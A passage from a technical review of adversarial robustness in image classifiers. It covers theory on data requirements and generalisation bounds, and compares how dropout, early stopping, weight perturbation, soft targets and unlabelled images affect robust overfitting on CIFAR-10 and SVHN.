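Schmidt and colleagues (2018) studied a task in which a robust classifier exists but takes much more data to find. In the version that Carmon and colleagues use, each input has d numbers. Inputs with label +1 scatter around a vector μ and those with label −1 around −μ. The squares of μ's entries add up to d, so a typical entry has size 1. The noise in each number has variance √(d·n₀), where n₀ is a number of examples from which one can learn a classifier that is right at least two-thirds of the time. Getting useful robust accuracy takes about

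ε²·√(d/n₀)

times as many examples, apart from constants and a logarithm. With ε at 0.2 and d at a million times n₀, this factor is 0.04 × 1,000, or 40.

A simple classifier makes the reason visible. It multiplies each training input by its label, averages the results, and uses the averages as its weights. If every entry of μ is 1 or −1, its expected accuracies on new inputs follow from the normal distribution:

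| Training examples | Clean test accuracy (%) | Adversarial test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| n₀ | 84 | 0 |
| 10 × n₀ | 99.9 | 3 |
| 40 × n₀ | over 99.9 | 88 |
| 160 × n₀ | over 99.9 | over 99.9 |

With 10 × n₀ examples, each weight has a true value of size 1 and sampling noise with a standard deviation of 10. On a clean input, the effects of this noise mostly cancel across the input's many numbers. But the attacker sees the weights and moves every number in the harmful direction, so the effects add up. The attack lowers the average score by about 1.6 times its normal size, enough to reverse nearly every answer.

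The same classifier withstands the attack on almost 100% of the training inputs at every sample size in the table, because each training input is part of the average that forms the weights. With 10 × n₀ examples, it therefore has an adversarial gap of about 97 points and a clean gap of 0.1 points. The adversarial gap comes from a shortage of data, not from an unsuitable loss or a faulty optimiser.

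Schmidt and colleagues also proved a lower limit on the number of examples that holds for every learning method, so in this model it applies to adversarial training, TRADES and the label-only loss alike. Carmon and colleagues proved that most of the additional examples can be unlabelled. However, the lower limit has a factor of 8 log d in the denominator, which makes it smaller than n₀ in the case above. It proves a need for extra data only when d is larger still compared with n₀. The factor of 40 does not carry over to CIFAR-10 either, because photographs are very different from two clouds of random noise.

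### Correct extra examples can raise the test error

The Gaussian model explains low accuracy under attack, but robust networks also lose accuracy on clean images. Raghunathan and colleagues use linear regression to show how this can happen even when every added example has the correct label.

Suppose a model has three weights, and the only training point determines the third one exactly. The data leave the other two open, and their true values are (1, 0). Many choices fit the data, so the method takes the one with the smallest sum of squares, (0, 0). The inputs have a variance of 1 in the first open direction and 10 in the second. The expected squared error on new inputs is then

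1 × (0 − 1)² + 10 × (0 − 0)² = 1

Now add a point along (1, 1) with its correct value, 1 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 1. The two open weights must add up to 1, and the smallest pair that does so is (½, ½). The test error becomes

1 × (½ − 1)² + 10 × (½ − 0)² = 2.75

Adding the new point halved the error in the first weight but introduced an error in the second, whose input varies much more. With these true weights, the point raises the test error whenever the second input's variance is more than three times the first's. If the variances were equal, the point would lower the test error from 1 to 0.5.

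Both the data and the training method contribute to this result. One more correct data point along (1, −1) would determine both weights and bring the error to zero. The error would also fall if the method selected for small predictions on typical inputs instead of small weights. More than one solution fits the incomplete data, and selecting the one with small weights does not match how the inputs vary.

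Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the same effect by fitting smooth curves to a staircase. A few points from the staircase lie close to a straight line, so the ordinary fit is nearly straight and its overall error is small. Adding slightly shifted copies of each point, which correspond to the perturbed images in adversarial training, forces the curve to reproduce the flat steps near the data. The curve stays smooth between those steps but has large errors where data are scarce.

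On CIFAR-10, they found that the difference in clean error between adversarial and ordinary training shrinks as the labelled training set grows. This suggests that the difference comes from limited data rather than from a permanent conflict between robustness and accuracy. They also describe a model by Min and colleagues in which the difference first grows and then shrinks as data are added, provided the perturbations are small. When perturbations are large enough to change the correct answer, the difference persists even with unlimited data.

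Computation can also be an obstacle. Yang and colleagues cite a construction by Bubeck and colleagues in which a robust and accurate classifier exists but takes far more computation to find than one that is merely accurate.

### Bounds from Rademacher complexity

General theory tries to limit the gap without modelling the data in such detail. One approach measures how flexible a set of functions is. For n examples zᵢ and random signs ξᵢ, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, the Rademacher complexity of a set of functions is

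E [ max over f of (1/n) · Σᵢ ξᵢ · f(zᵢ) ]

A set of functions has high Rademacher complexity if, for almost any random assignment of signs to the training examples, some function in the set matches them. Such a set can also fit accidental patterns in the training data. With high probability, the test loss exceeds the training loss by at most twice the Rademacher complexity of the losses plus a small term that shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples.

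More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, applied this to the squared loss under the worst change to the input within straight-line distance ρ. For any function f, the worst loss at an input depends only on the highest and lowest values of f within that distance. Both values vary with the input no faster than f itself. It follows that the complexity of the worst-case loss is at most eight times that of the functions with the same Lipschitz constant L.

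The functions are so complex that the bound is too loose to predict a gap for a real network. The bound grows with L and shrinks only as n^(−1/d), where n is the number of images and d is the number of values per image. For CIFAR-10, with 50,000 images and 3,072 values per image, n^(−1/d) is 0.996. Halving it would take 2³⁰⁷² times as many images. Even if photographs varied in only 20 directions, so that d were 20, halving it would take about a million times as many.

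More and colleagues also prove a lower limit on the gap, which is more informative here. Let σ² be the noise in the labels, meaning the squared error that even the best predictor makes. Then

robust gap ≥ σ² − ( √(clean training loss) + L·ρ )²

Suppose σ² is 0.09 and the predictor fits the training labels exactly. The gap is then at least 0.05 if L·ρ is 0.2, and at least 0.08 if L·ρ is 0.1. The smoother predictor has the larger guaranteed gap because its loss on attacked training points is lower, while its test loss cannot fall below 0.09.

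This inequality belongs to research on the "law of robustness", which Bubeck, Li and Nagaraj introduced for two-layer neural networks. Bubeck and Sellke then proved a more general version, in which, under certain assumptions about the data, a model needs about n·d parameters to fit noisy data smoothly. Wu and colleagues later proved for much more general data that L must grow at least in proportion to n^(1/d). More and colleagues obtain the same rate from the robust loss, and when they consider only predictors with a small loss, their lower bound on L also depends on the perturbation radius.

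von Berg and colleagues extend the law to classifiers and replace L with class stability S, the average distance to the decision boundary. With p parameters, the main term of their bound on the complexity is proportional to

(1/S) · √( p / (n·d) )

A classifier that stays far from its boundary on average therefore has a smaller bound, even if it has many parameters. Conversely, fitting the training data better than the best achievable error rate while keeping S large requires about n·d parameters, which is 154 million for CIFAR-10, ignoring constants. The paper leaves open whether this necessary condition is also sufficient. The ViT-Large network in the 2025 benchmark had 307 million parameters and still had an adversarial gap of 52 points after adversarial training.

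Their bound applies to accuracy on clean inputs, so it does not directly limit the adversarial gap. Both 2026 papers also assume that even the best predictor makes some errors. If the classes were separated and the labels correct, as in Yang and colleagues' theorem, the best predictor would make no errors, and the lower limit would not constrain the gap.

### Bounds from algorithmic stability

The other approach studies the training procedure. If replacing one training example barely changes the final weights, the network cannot depend much on any particular example, and the gap must be small. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, derived such a bound for several computers that train together and exchange weights. For a single computer with N examples, T training steps and a constant step size s, it becomes

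gap ≤ 2·A·s·T·( B·ε + A/N )

A limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and B limits how fast the gradient for the weights changes with the input. The A/N term comes from replacing one training example and shrinks as the training set grows. The B·ε term comes from the attack, because two almost identical sets of weights can have worst perturbations up to 2ε apart, which can make their gradients noticeably different. Each training step may then push the two sets of weights further apart.

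With A and B both equal to 1, ε at 0.031 and 50,000 examples, the attack term is about 1,550 times the other term. Ten times as much data would lower the bound by less than 0.1%. The bound's weak dependence on data is probably a weakness of the proof. In logistic regression, for example, the actual gap after a fixed amount of training goes to zero with enough data.

The theorem requires a convex loss, one in which every local minimum is also a global minimum, so it does not apply to neural networks. Hosseini and colleagues tested it on logistic regression with 200 features, using ten computers with ten examples each. The gap grew with both the perturbation radius and the number of steps, as the theorem predicts.

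Robust overfitting only partly fits the bound. Like the bound, the adversarial gap of neural networks keeps growing during training. But the bound grows with the sum of the step sizes, and robust overfitting typically starts after the step size has been cut. In Rice and colleagues' 200-epoch schedule, the last 100 epochs add only 5.5% to that sum, yet almost all the overfitting happens during them.

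### What the bounds predict for the three losses

A Rademacher bound depends on the kind of function that training produces, not on the loss used. With other things equal, smoother networks, such as those from TRADES with a high β, should have smaller gaps. In the 2020 comparison, TRADES with β = 6 has a smaller adversarial gap than adversarial training on every dataset except SVHN. But ordinary training produces the least smooth networks and almost no adversarial gap, because its networks often fail under attack even on the training images.

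Hosseini and colleagues' theorem covers plain adversarial training, so applying it to the other two losses takes some guesswork. In the label-only loss, only a share λ/(1 + λ) comes from attacked images. The attack term in the bound should shrink to the same share, so the gap should grow with λ and be largest for adversarial training. The measured gaps follow this order on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet but not on SVHN or MNIST. On CIFAR-10, the label-only networks also started with a learning rate one-tenth as large, which would lower the bound regardless of the loss.

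For TRADES, the same reasoning multiplies the attack term by β, so it predicts a larger gap as β rises. The Rademacher argument predicts a smaller one. The measured gap on CIFAR-10 grows from β = 1 to β = 3 and then shrinks at β = 6. Neither kind of bound explains the differences between the three losses.

### Why does smoothness seem to hurt here?

In linear classification, limiting the Lipschitz constant gives a larger margin and better generalisation. Yang and colleagues remark that their networks do the opposite, since the methods that make them smooth also give them large gaps. Part of the contrast comes from measuring generalisation by the gap. Adversarial training improves accuracy on attacked test images, but it improves accuracy on attacked training images even more, so the gap is large. The lower limit from More and colleagues has the same feature.

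The linear result is also about the margin relative to the Lipschitz constant. It fixes the margin, for example at 1, and minimises the constant. Yang and colleagues report only the constants, measured on test images, where the robust networks are still fairly smooth. Smoothness therefore seems to carry over to new images, and the main problem may be that the margins do not. This is a guess, because they don't report the margins or the constants on training images.

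Linear classifiers can also have large gaps. In the Gaussian example with 10 × n₀ examples, the training inputs lie on average 12.6 from the decision boundary, 63 times the attacker's radius, but the classifier labels only 3% of new inputs correctly under attack. With 160 × n₀ examples, the average distance on the training inputs falls to 3.4, and the classifier labels nearly all new inputs correctly under attack. A large margin on the training data indicates robustness on new inputs only if there are enough data for the number of dimensions.

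The larger clean gap is harder to dismiss, because it reflects a real loss of accuracy on clean test images. The regression example suggests a cause. A correct constraint helps if the method's preference among the remaining solutions suits the data, and can do harm otherwise. The linear theory assumes that a large-margin separating line exists, so preferring smooth solutions leads towards a good classifier. Requiring smoothness within 0.031 of each of 50,000 training images restricts a deep network much less, and the network's behaviour outside those regions depends on the architecture and the optimiser.

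## How far do dropout, early stopping and other regularisers narrow the gaps?

In Yang and colleagues' experiments, dropout cut the adversarial gaps of robust networks by 69 to 76% on SVHN and by 12 to 38% on CIFAR-10. The gaps narrowed mostly because accuracy on attacked training images fell, and on CIFAR-10 only the TRADES networks became harder to attack. Early stopping is simpler and seems to help adversarial training more than dropout does. Applying small worst-case changes to the weights during training raises robustness further, even when networks trained with and without these changes are compared at their best checkpoints.

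### Dropout

Dropout sets the outputs of a random share of a network's units to zero at every training step, so that no unit can depend too heavily on particular others. It scales up the remaining outputs to compensate, and all units stay on at test time. Yang and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.5 on SVHN and 0.2 on CIFAR-10, with one run per setting. Each cell below gives the result without dropout, then with it. All attacks are PGD-10.

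| SVHN | Adversarial test accuracy (%) | Adversarial gap (points) | Clean test accuracy (%) | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 54.17 → 57.90 | 25.74 → 6.48 | 91.68 → 93.05 | 16.51 → 11.68 |
| Label-only, λ = 2 | 51.39 → 55.22 | 36.02 → 11.30 | 92.39 → 95.19 | 23.17 → 17.59 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 54.37 → 62.41 | 33.33 → 7.91 | 91.85 → 94.10 | 10.15 → 4.99 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 58.12 → 63.24 | 23.88 → 5.97 | 91.83 → 93.46 | 5.20 → 3.30 |

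| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial test accuracy (%) | Adversarial gap (points) | Clean test accuracy (%) | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 43.51 → 43.07 | 49.94 → 44.05 | 83.51 → 85.20 | 26.23 → 31.59 |
| Label-only, λ = 2 | 41.75 → 40.24 | 43.54 → 33.07 | 83.87 → 85.49 | 23.80 → 34.45 |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 46.63 → 49.01 | 47.67 → 35.03 | 85.55 → 86.43 | 22.42 → 14.69 |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 48.58 → 52.32 | 42.65 → 26.49 | 84.46 → 84.69 | 13.05 → 8.13 |

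On SVHN, dropout improves every figure in the table. On CIFAR-10, it also improves every figure for both TRADES networks, but it makes the networks trained with adversarial training and label-only robust self-training less smooth and slightly less robust. Yang and colleagues first say that dropout makes networks smoother only on SVHN and for TRADES on CIFAR-10. A paragraph later, they write that it lowers the local Lipschitz constant for all methods, which their CIFAR-10 results contradict.

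The 20% rise for adversarial training could be chance, since the two adversarially trained SVHN networks in the same paper differ by 27%. The 45% rise for label-only robust self-training is less likely to be chance, as are the falls for TRADES, whose constants are 53% to 103% higher without dropout than with it.

TRADES may benefit more because its loss compares two outputs of the same network. If dropout switches off different units for the clean and the perturbed image, the divergence term also penalises any change that the missing units cause. The other two losses have no such term. Yang and colleagues did not test this idea, and it does not explain why all three losses produced smoother networks on SVHN.

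Adding each gap to the test accuracy gives the training accuracy, which shows how much each one contributes to the narrowing. For TRADES with β = 6 on CIFAR-10, the gap shrinks by 16.2 points. Accuracy on attacked training images falls by 12.4 points, from 91.23% to 78.81%, and accuracy on attacked test images rises by 3.7. For label-only robust self-training, the gap shrinks by 10.5 points even though accuracy falls on both sets, by 12.0 points on the training images and 1.5 on the test images.

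These results hold under the stronger multi-targeted attack. The accuracy of TRADES with β = 6 rises from 46.05% to 49.72% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.82% to 58.53% on SVHN, while adversarial training and label-only robust self-training again lose about one percentage point on CIFAR-10. The gaps under that attack are uncertain because the appendix repeats the PGD-10 gaps beside the multi-targeted accuracies, although another of its tables gives slightly different gaps for the same CIFAR-10 networks.

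Dropout also recovers some clean accuracy. On SVHN, label-only robust self-training with dropout comes within 1.5 points of the ordinary network (95.19% against 96.66%). On CIFAR-10, the best robust network is still 7.4 points behind, compared with 8.3 without dropout. The clean generalisation gaps there remain between 12 and 15 points. These results only modestly support the idea that standard generalisation tools can remove the conflict between accuracy and robustness.

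### Early stopping and other standard remedies

Early stopping means keeping the checkpoint that was most robust during training instead of the last one. Choosing it by test accuracy would leak information from the test set, so Rice and colleagues chose it using 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 training images. The chosen ResNet-18 checkpoint had a robust error of 46.9% on the test set, only 0.2 percentage points higher than the 46.7% of the best checkpoint by test error.

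They also tried four other common remedies for overfitting with the same network:

- An ℓ1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute values of the weights to the loss.
- An ℓ2 penalty, or weight decay, adds the sum of their squares.
- Cutout hides a random square patch of each training image.
- Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images, with their labels averaged in the same proportion.

For each remedy, the table shows the best of several strengths tried, with the reported errors converted to accuracies. For early stopping, "final" means the checkpoint selected using held-out images.

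| | Adversarial, best (%) | Adversarial, final (%) | Fall (points) | Clean, final (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping | 53.3 | 53.1 | 0.2 | 81.8 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 51.4 | 47.0 | 4.4 | 84.1 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 53.6 | 44.8 | 8.8 | 84.3 |
| Cutout | 53.3 | 51.2 | 2.1 | 83.2 |
| Mixup | 53.7 | 50.9 | 2.8 | 76.7 |

(The ℓ2 row involves two printing errors. The main text gives the final robust error as 55.2% and repeats that number in place of the difference. The appendix gives a final error of 51.4% but a difference of 8.8 points, which fits only the 55.2%.)

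None of the four remedies matches early stopping if training runs to the end. Combining them with early stopping adds at most 0.4 points, too little to matter. Only extra unlabelled images clearly improve on early stopping alone. However, the early-stopped network is less accurate on clean images than the networks trained with weight penalties or cutout.

Very strong weight penalties removed the gap between training and test curves, but the networks were less robust on test images than those trained with lighter penalties. Lighter penalties did not prevent robust overfitting, and Rice and colleagues found no penalty strength that avoided both problems.

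### Does dropout add anything to early stopping?

Rice and colleagues describe dropout but do not test it. Two NeurIPS reviewers of Yang and colleagues' paper asked for a comparison with early stopping, and one of them wrote that dropout did not resolve the conflict between accuracy and robustness. The published paper discusses Rice and colleagues' findings but does not include the comparison.

Yang and colleagues probably evaluated their networks at the end of training, so dropout might help mainly by slowing robust overfitting. A network without it might do just as well if stopped earlier.

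On CIFAR-10, early stopping and dropout can be compared roughly and indirectly. In experiments by Rice and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues, early stopping (choosing the best checkpoint instead of the last) gained 3 to 8 points for adversarial training and 3 to 6 for TRADES. Dropout changed adversarial training by −0.4 points and TRADES with β = 6 by +3.7. Early stopping therefore looks clearly better for adversarial training. For TRADES the two are about equal, and these figures don't show whether their gains would add up. A proper test would compare the best checkpoints with and without dropout and measure their Lipschitz constants.

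### Perturbing the weights

Adversarial training looks for the worst change to each image. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* (2020) adds a search for the worst small change to the weights:

min over w of [ max over v of adversarial loss(w + v) ], where ‖vₗ‖ ≤ γ·‖wₗ‖ in every layer l

Here w is the weights, v is the change to them, and γ is the largest relative change allowed, typically 0.005. The limit is relative because the absolute size of a layer's weights means little. In a ReLU network, multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 doesn't change any output. One training step goes as follows.

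1. Find adversarial examples for the batch with ten PGD steps.
2. Move the weights one step in the direction that raises the average loss on these examples, up to the limit.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the changed weights.
4. Undo the change, and use this gradient to update the original weights.

The extra work adds about 8% to training time and is meant to find weights around which the adversarial loss is flat. The training and test images define slightly different losses, so the best weights for one are not quite the best for the other. If the loss is flat around the chosen weights, this mismatch should do less harm.

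The following results are accuracies of ResNet-18 networks under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Each experiment was repeated five times, with standard deviations below 0.4 points.

| | Adversarial training, best (%) | Adversarial training, last (%) | With weight perturbation, best (%) | With weight perturbation, last (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.36 | 44.49 | 59.12 | 55.87 |
| CIFAR-10 | 52.79 | 44.44 | 55.39 | 54.73 |
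| CIFAR-100 | 27.22 | 20.82 | 30.71 | 30.28 |

Weight perturbation almost eliminates robust overfitting on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and on SVHN it reduces the fall in robust accuracy from the best checkpoint to the last from 8.9 points to 3.3. It also improves the best checkpoints by 2.6 to 5.8 points, so it does more than replace early stopping. In the same CIFAR-10 setup, ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties, cutout and mixup again failed to beat an early-stopped network.

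The method also works with other losses. These are the best checkpoints of Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, without and then with weight perturbation:

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 86.07 → 85.57 | 52.60 → 54.04 |
| TRADES | 84.65 → 85.36 | 53.08 → 56.17 |
| MART | 84.17 → 84.43 | 51.10 → 54.23 |
| Robust self-training with unlabelled images | 89.69 → 88.25 | 59.53 → 60.05 |

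As with dropout, TRADES gains more (3.1 points) than adversarial training (1.4 points). Robust self-training gains only half a point, perhaps because the unlabelled images had already prevented much of the overfitting, and it loses 1.4 points of clean accuracy.

Here too, the network with the smallest gap was not the most robust. Setting γ to 0.02 gave the smallest gap of any setting tried, but accuracy under attack fell on both training and test images. Early stopping also keeps the gap small. The ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 reached its best test accuracy around epoch 100, when it withstood the attack on about 60% of training images and its gap was about 7 points. By epoch 200 the gap had grown to 41 points. But weight perturbation, which allows training to continue past epoch 100, produced a more robust network than early stopping did.

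The paper supports the method with a bound on the test error. The bound includes the training error, the average rise in that error under random changes to the weights, and a term that depends on the number of examples. The worst-case rise is at least as large as the average, so keeping it small also keeps the bound small. But the bound cannot fully explain why the method works. Training with random changes would reduce the average directly, yet changes of up to 30% of the weights' size left robustness almost unchanged, and changes of 60% or more reduced it.

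### Flat minima and weight averaging

In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) tested whether flatness correlates with robustness more generally. They randomly changed each layer's weights by up to half their size, then found new adversarial examples for the changed network and measured how much the adversarial loss rose on test images. They also measured the rise under the worst-case change of up to about 0.5%.

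On CIFAR-10, networks with a lower adversarial test loss also tended to be flatter. This held for TRADES, MART, weight perturbation, weight decay and training with unlabelled images. Flatness also declined as a network overfitted, so early stopping selects a flatter network. The relationship was stronger when flatness was measured with random weight changes than with worst-case ones. This fits poorly with the usual explanation of weight perturbation, which trains against worst-case changes. A network trained that way also still looked very sharp in plots of its loss along worst-case directions.

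Weight averaging is another way to look for flat regions. It replaces the final weights with the average of the network's weights at many points in training. Individual updates overshoot in different directions, and averaging cancels some of this movement. Stutz and colleagues count it among the methods that explicitly seek flatter minima, and they cite earlier work in which it improved robustness on new images.

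Stutz and colleagues found that label smoothing, which replaces the label's probability of 1 with a slightly lower one, reduced overfitting in the adversarial loss but did not reduce adversarial error by a similar amount. In ordinary adversarial training, the loss on attacked test images rose to around 4, whereas a network that gave all ten classes equal probability would have a loss of only 2.3. Much of that loss comes from images that the network misclassifies with high confidence, so a method that only makes the network less confident can lower the loss a great deal without making many more images robust.

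Flatness in the weights also differs from local smoothness, which concerns changes to the input. The score w·x has slope w with respect to the input x and slope x with respect to the weight w, so either slope can be small while the other is large. Weight perturbation may well lower the Lipschitz constant, but we cannot conclude that it does from its effect on flatness.

### Changing the targets

Huang and colleagues changed the labels instead of the weights. Their self-adaptive training starts from the given labels and, after a set number of epochs, mixes in the network's own predictions. In each epoch, the target t for an image becomes

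t ← 0.9·t + 0.1·p

where p is the list of probabilities that the network currently gives the image. Suppose that an image has the label "cat" but the network keeps giving "cat" a probability of 0.2 and "dog" 0.8. The target for "cat" falls to 0.92 after one epoch and 0.48 after ten, by which time "dog" has become the preferred answer. The method also weights each image by the largest entry in its target, so an image with an undecided target counts for about half as much as one with a certain target. This should keep the network from memorising images whose labels it finds implausible.

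With TRADES, the adaptive targets replace the labels in the cross-entropy term, and the divergence term is unchanged. Huang and colleagues trained this version on CIFAR-10 with β = 6 and began updating the targets after epoch 70, just before robust overfitting usually begins. Accuracy was 1 to 3 points higher than with plain TRADES, both under 20-step PGD and, in the extended version of their paper, under AutoAttack. The gain is similar to that from weight perturbation, and the only notable extra requirement is memory for one list of probabilities per image. TRADES was their only baseline under attack, so the effect on plain adversarial training is unclear.

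*Annealing Self-Distillation Rectification Improves Adversarial Training* (2023) also replaces hard labels with softer targets, partly produced by the network being trained. On CIFAR-10, plots of the adversarial loss were flatter than for adversarial training when either the weights or the image changed. The flatness around the image comes closest to local smoothness, but the plots show the loss rather than the scores, and soft targets may have made the scores smaller.

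## How far does more data narrow the gaps?

On CIFAR-10, extra training images have raised robust accuracy more than changes to the loss or regularisation. Half a million unlabelled photographs added about 7 points of adversarial accuracy to TRADES, and the best networks trained on generated images classify more than 70% of test images correctly under AutoAttack. Most of these studies report only test accuracy, so they show that robustness generalises better to new images, but they seldom show how large the remaining gaps are.

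### Why unlabelled images can be enough

In the Gaussian model, learning a robust classifier takes many more examples than learning an accurate one. Carmon and colleagues proved that the additional examples need no labels. Their procedure trains the averaging classifier from the earlier example on n₀ labelled inputs, then uses it to assign pseudo-labels to a much larger unlabelled set. Applying the same averaging to the pseudo-labelled set gives the final weights.

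Wrong pseudo-labels do limited harm because they only cancel some of the correct ones. A correctly labelled input contributes the true vector μ plus noise, and a wrongly labelled one contributes −μ plus noise. In the earlier example, the first classifier is right on 84% of inputs and wrong on 16%, so the final weights approach (0.84 − 0.16)·μ = 0.68·μ. Shrinking all the weights of a linear classifier by the same factor doesn't change its answers, so the only real obstacle is the noise, which averages out as the sample grows.

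The weaker signal still has a price. Noise falls with the square root of the sample size, so self-training needs about 1/0.68² times as many inputs, or a little over twice as many. In the example, about 86·n₀ unlabelled inputs give the same 88% adversarial accuracy as 40·n₀ labelled ones. The theorem itself is much more cautious. It guarantees a robust error of at most 0.1% from n₀ labels and

288 · n₀ · ε²·√(d/n₀)

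unlabelled inputs, if ε²·√(d/n₀) is large enough. The matching guarantee for labelled inputs has a 4 in place of the 288. Most of this difference arises because the proof assumes a net push of only one-sixth.

Irrelevant inputs increase the amount of unlabelled data needed more than wrong labels do. If only a share α of the unlabelled inputs belongs to either class and the rest is noise, the number of relevant inputs needed grows by a factor of 1/α. If half are relevant, one needs twice as many relevant inputs and four times as many inputs in total.

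Uesato and colleagues proved a similar result for a version of the model with less noise, in which a single labelled example is enough to start. Both proofs rely on the labelling mistakes being unrelated to most of the input's features. A real network tends to mislabel particular kinds of photographs, so its mistakes may not cancel out as fully.

### Removing the trade-off in linear regression

The Gaussian result concerns accuracy under attack. Raghunathan and colleagues asked whether unlabelled data can also prevent the loss of clean accuracy, and proved that it can in linear regression under three assumptions:

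- The target is an exact linear function of the input, without noise.
- No allowed perturbation changes the true target.
- There are unlimited unlabelled inputs, so the learner knows exactly how inputs vary.

Their estimator considers only weights that fit every labelled example and keep the same prediction under every allowed perturbation of each input, labelled or unlabelled. Among these, it picks the weights whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of an ordinary model. They prove that these weights have a clean error no higher than the ordinary model's, and a robust error equal to their own clean error.

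The second half follows directly, since perturbations change neither the predictions nor the targets. For the first half, measure the distance between two models by the average squared difference between their predictions. A model's clean error is then its distance from the true weights. The true weights satisfy all the constraints, so they lie in the set that the estimator searches. That set is flat, like a line or a plane, and the estimator picks the point in it nearest to the ordinary model. The ordinary model, the chosen point and the true weights therefore form a right-angled triangle, and by Pythagoras

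ordinary model's error = chosen model's error + distance between the two models

The last term cannot be negative, so the chosen model's error cannot exceed the ordinary model's.

The earlier regression example shows the size of the effect. There, an extra point forced two weights to add up to 1, and picking the smallest such weights raised the error from 1 to 2.75. Picking the weights whose predictions are closest to the ordinary model's gives (10/11, 1/11) instead of (½, ½), and the error falls to 0.09. (The extra point isn't a perturbation in the theorem's sense, but the argument only needs a constraint that the true weights satisfy.)

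The theorem only partly describes neural networks on CIFAR-10. At small perturbation radii, Raghunathan and colleagues found that robust self-training had a lower clean error than ordinary training at every size of labelled set they tried, and a lower robust error than adversarial training. Its clean-error advantage over adversarial training was about three times as large with few labels as with many, which fits the idea that the trade-off comes from limited data. At the usual radius of 8/255, however, some of the trade-off remained. Their two networks reached at most 91.8% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for ordinary training.

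Another set of experiments used rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with small shifts. Clean accuracy was 94.6% with ordinary training, 95.0% with training on the worst of ten random transformations, and 95.8% when unlabelled images were added to the worst-of-ten training. Adding these images also raised accuracy under attack from 73.9% to 75.1%. Ordinary training had no unlabelled images in these comparisons, though, so part of the advantage on clean images may come from the data alone. On the same half-million images, self-training with the ordinary loss reached 96.4% clean accuracy, higher than either robust network at 8/255.

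### Results with unlabelled photographs

Carmon and colleagues tested the full method on CIFAR-10 with a radius of 8/255 and on SVHN with a radius of 4/255. SVHN comes with 531,000 extra labelled images, so they could hide those labels and measure how much worse the method did with pseudo-labels than with the true ones.

| | Clean accuracy (%) | Adversarial accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, TRADES, 50,000 labelled | 84.9 | 55.4 |
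| CIFAR-10, with 500,000 unlabelled | 89.7 | 62.5 |
| SVHN, 73,000 labelled | 94.7 | 75.3 |
| SVHN, with 531,000 unlabelled | 97.1 | 86.0 |
| SVHN, 604,000 labelled | 97.5 | 86.4 |

On SVHN, the true labels added only 0.4 points each to standard and robust accuracy. Across all the SVHN experiments, including those with certified accuracy, they added at most about one point. The extra images provided nearly all the benefit, although they are easier than the originals.

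The gain on CIFAR-10 is unlikely to reflect a weak attack, because certified accuracy rose too. At a radius of 2/255, the share of test images that the noise-based version provably classifies correctly rose from 58.6% to 63.8%. The number of labels mattered little. Training with 8,000 labels and the same 500,000 extra images gave higher robust accuracy than training on all 50,000 labelled images alone. The extra images had diminishing returns, since the first 100,000 gave about half the gain, but Carmon and colleagues warn that tuning difficulties make this trend hard to judge. Stronger augmentation of the labelled images, with cutout or AutoAugment, gave essentially no improvement.

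Uesato and colleagues started with far fewer labels and hid the labels of the remaining training images. They used both fixed and online targets, with a perturbation radius of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on SVHN.

| | Few labels only (%) | Plus unlabelled images (%) | Same images, all labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4,000 labels and 32,000 further images | 32.5 | 54.1 | 55.5 |
| SVHN, 1,000 labels and 60,000 further images | 66.0 | 84.4 | 86.2 |

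The paper reports that unlabelled images capture over 95% of the improvement from labelled ones. Calculated from these figures, the share is 94% on CIFAR-10 and 91% on SVHN, so unlabelled images still provide most of the improvement. The paper's higher percentages (97.6% and 97.9%) seem to come from dividing one accuracy by the other, instead of one gain by the other.

To see why pseudo-labels work so well, they trained with increasingly inaccurate ones. Adversarial accuracy hardly changed as the labelling network's error rate rose from 7% to 23%. Even at a 48% error rate, it was 6.3 points higher than without the unlabelled images. In ordinary training, by contrast, clean accuracy fell by about 0.8 points for each additional point of label error. This supports their view that unlabelled images mainly improve stability.

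The choice of images matters more. When Uesato and colleagues drew the 32,000 unlabelled images from 80 Million Tiny Images instead of CIFAR-10, adversarial accuracy dropped by 5.5 points. They then trained a 34-layer Wide ResNet on the full CIFAR-10 training set plus images from Tiny Images. TRADES without extra images had 52.58% accuracy under the multi-targeted attack. Adding 100,000 images raised this to 52.64% and adding 200,000 raised it to 53.35%, but adding 500,000 lowered it to 48.99% and reduced clean accuracy to 78.34%. They attribute the decline to the larger number of images outside the ten classes.

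Carmon and colleagues used the same number of images from the same collection and gained 7 points. Their selection may have been cleaner, since their classifier had an eleventh class for images that didn't belong. Uesato and colleagues ranked images by the confidence of a network trained only on CIFAR-10, which had no way to reject images that didn't belong. Their networks fitted the larger sets poorly, with low robust accuracy even on training images. A 106-layer network trained with 200,000 extra images reached 56.30%.

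### Does extra data stop robust overfitting?

Rice and colleagues added Carmon and colleagues' 500,000 images to adversarial training of a ResNet-18. The best checkpoint had a robust error of 40.2%, compared with 46.7% without the images. Over the last five epochs, however, the error averaged 47.1%, with a standard deviation of 4.3 points.

This looks like robust overfitting, but they attribute it to large swings from one epoch to the next, and their training curves show no severe steady decline. Sampling error on 10,000 test images is about half a point, too small to explain the swings, so some checkpoints must really be better than others. It should therefore be possible to choose a good one using a held-out set. The swings may be specific to these training settings. When Carmon and colleagues trained their network three times with the TRADES loss, its adversarial accuracy varied by only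 about 0.1 points either way.

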